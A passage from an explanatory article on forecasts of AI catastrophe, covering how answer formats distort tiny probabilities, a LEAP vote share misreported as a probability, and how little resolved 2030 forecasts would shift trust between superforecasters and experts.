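The public's answer fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, and superforecasters' answers would probably move less. The table starts from the probability that superforecasters gave in 2022 for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by 800 million.

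| Shift in tenfold steps, compared with the public's | Forecast | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 |
| A tenth as large | 1 in 38,000 | about 21,000 |
| Half as large | 1 in 7.7 million | about 100 |

A government weighing a safety rule would reach different decisions depending on whether it used the first or the last row. So 0.01 percent is best read as "very unlikely" from a person answering in percentages, and it isn't reliable enough for a cost-benefit calculation. The comparison between superforecasters and experts is more reliable than either group's figure because both answered in the same format, although the format might have inflated one group's answers more than the other's.

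This problem largely doesn't affect forecasts of smaller disasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20 and 80 percent. LEAP's medians for a harm event by 2050 were within that range, at 62, 70 and 35 percent. Its medians for an AI catastrophe by the same date were 2 percent or less, and every XPT median for AI catastrophe or extinction was 12 percent or below. Someone who thinks a harm event is more likely than not wouldn't write "one in a million" just because a form asked for odds. They could still be wrong, but their answer would at least reflect what they believe.

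### A vote share mistaken for a probability

Researchers can misreport even a clear answer. In LEAP's question about the speed of AI progress, panellists predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute first reported these shares as probabilities of 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed two problems. First, panellists in 2030 will pick the scenario closest to reality, so some could vote for "rapid" even if the world falls well short of that scenario, which includes AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. Second, the share of votes a scenario is expected to win is not the probability that it will happen. Similarly, an analyst who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent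 sure that she will be elected.

Gita and Hugo are two invented panellists. Gita is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of her colleagues to be impressed enough to choose "rapid". Hugo thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everybody chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. If each reports an average expectation, both write 23, even though Gita thinks rapid progress has no chance and Hugo gives it a 23 percent chance.

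The institute's later correction matters for forecasts of disasters because LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. Combining those two forecasts into one requires a probability of rapid progress, which the question about votes doesn't provide. The error came from the report's description and doesn't suggest that the panellists answered badly. Outsiders could find it because the institute had published the wording.

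### What 2030 can settle

Many more forecasts come due by the end of 2030, including some from the XPT about AI. One is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Others concern spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the use of nuclear weapons. Both groups also expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each. These questions will show whether people who forecast accurately over eight years tend to hold a particular view of the long-run danger, which the first 38 questions could not.

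The questions about disaster will teach much less unless a disaster happens. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one of them gives an event a higher chance than the other. After the deadline, the reader's trust in each should be in proportion to the probability that forecaster had given to what happened. For the XPT's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030, if none occurs:

trust in the AI experts = 99.65 ÷ (99.65 + 99.99) = 49.9 percent

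The same calculation gives the other figures in this table. The last row compares the forecast implied by the LEAP experts' answers with a forecast of 32 percent for a harm event. Manifold's users gave that probability to a larger AI disaster before 2030.

| Event | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Trust in the higher forecast if it doesn't happen | Trust in the higher forecast if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
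| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 49.9% | 97% |
| Bostrom affirms artificial general intelligence by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 48% | 90% |
| Harm event by the end of 2031 | 16% | 32% | 45% | 67% |

A decade without a catastrophe would do almost nothing to settle the dispute about how likely one is. Extinction forecasts are even harder to test, since the higher one for 2030 was 0.02 percent. The biosecurity experts' forecast of a 0.3 percent chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths in 2028 is hard to test for the same reason.

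The MIT study's headline forecasts can be checked in September 2030 only if companies and governments add no new safeguards, because the forecasts assume they won't. Otherwise, that date would seem to offer a better test, since the study's probabilities are much higher. Judges would also have to decide whether several years of scams add up to a catastrophic loss.

That leaves the harm event as the only size of AI disaster in LEAP or the XPT for which forecasts could plausibly be tested within a few years. As the last row shows, one event would be weak evidence about who forecasts better, and it would be no help at all in choosing between the LEAP experts and the superforecasters, whose answers imply 16 and 18 percent. But somebody would have to rule on whether AI caused the deaths and whether they belonged to one event, and the ruling would show how usable the definition is before anyone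 needs it for a larger disaster.

LEAP could also measure how the event affected opinion. The panel has already estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the institute could ask the same people again within weeks and see how much each forecast had changed. So far, the only evidence on this comes from a few dozen people who said how they would react to imagined incidents. If the catastrophe forecasts stayed the same after a real incident, that would suggest panellists regard an infrastructure failure and a mass killing as separate dangers, and that they would learn little about the worst case from further harm events. If the forecasts rose sharply, the institute could ask again a year later, when panellists would know whether any government had acted.
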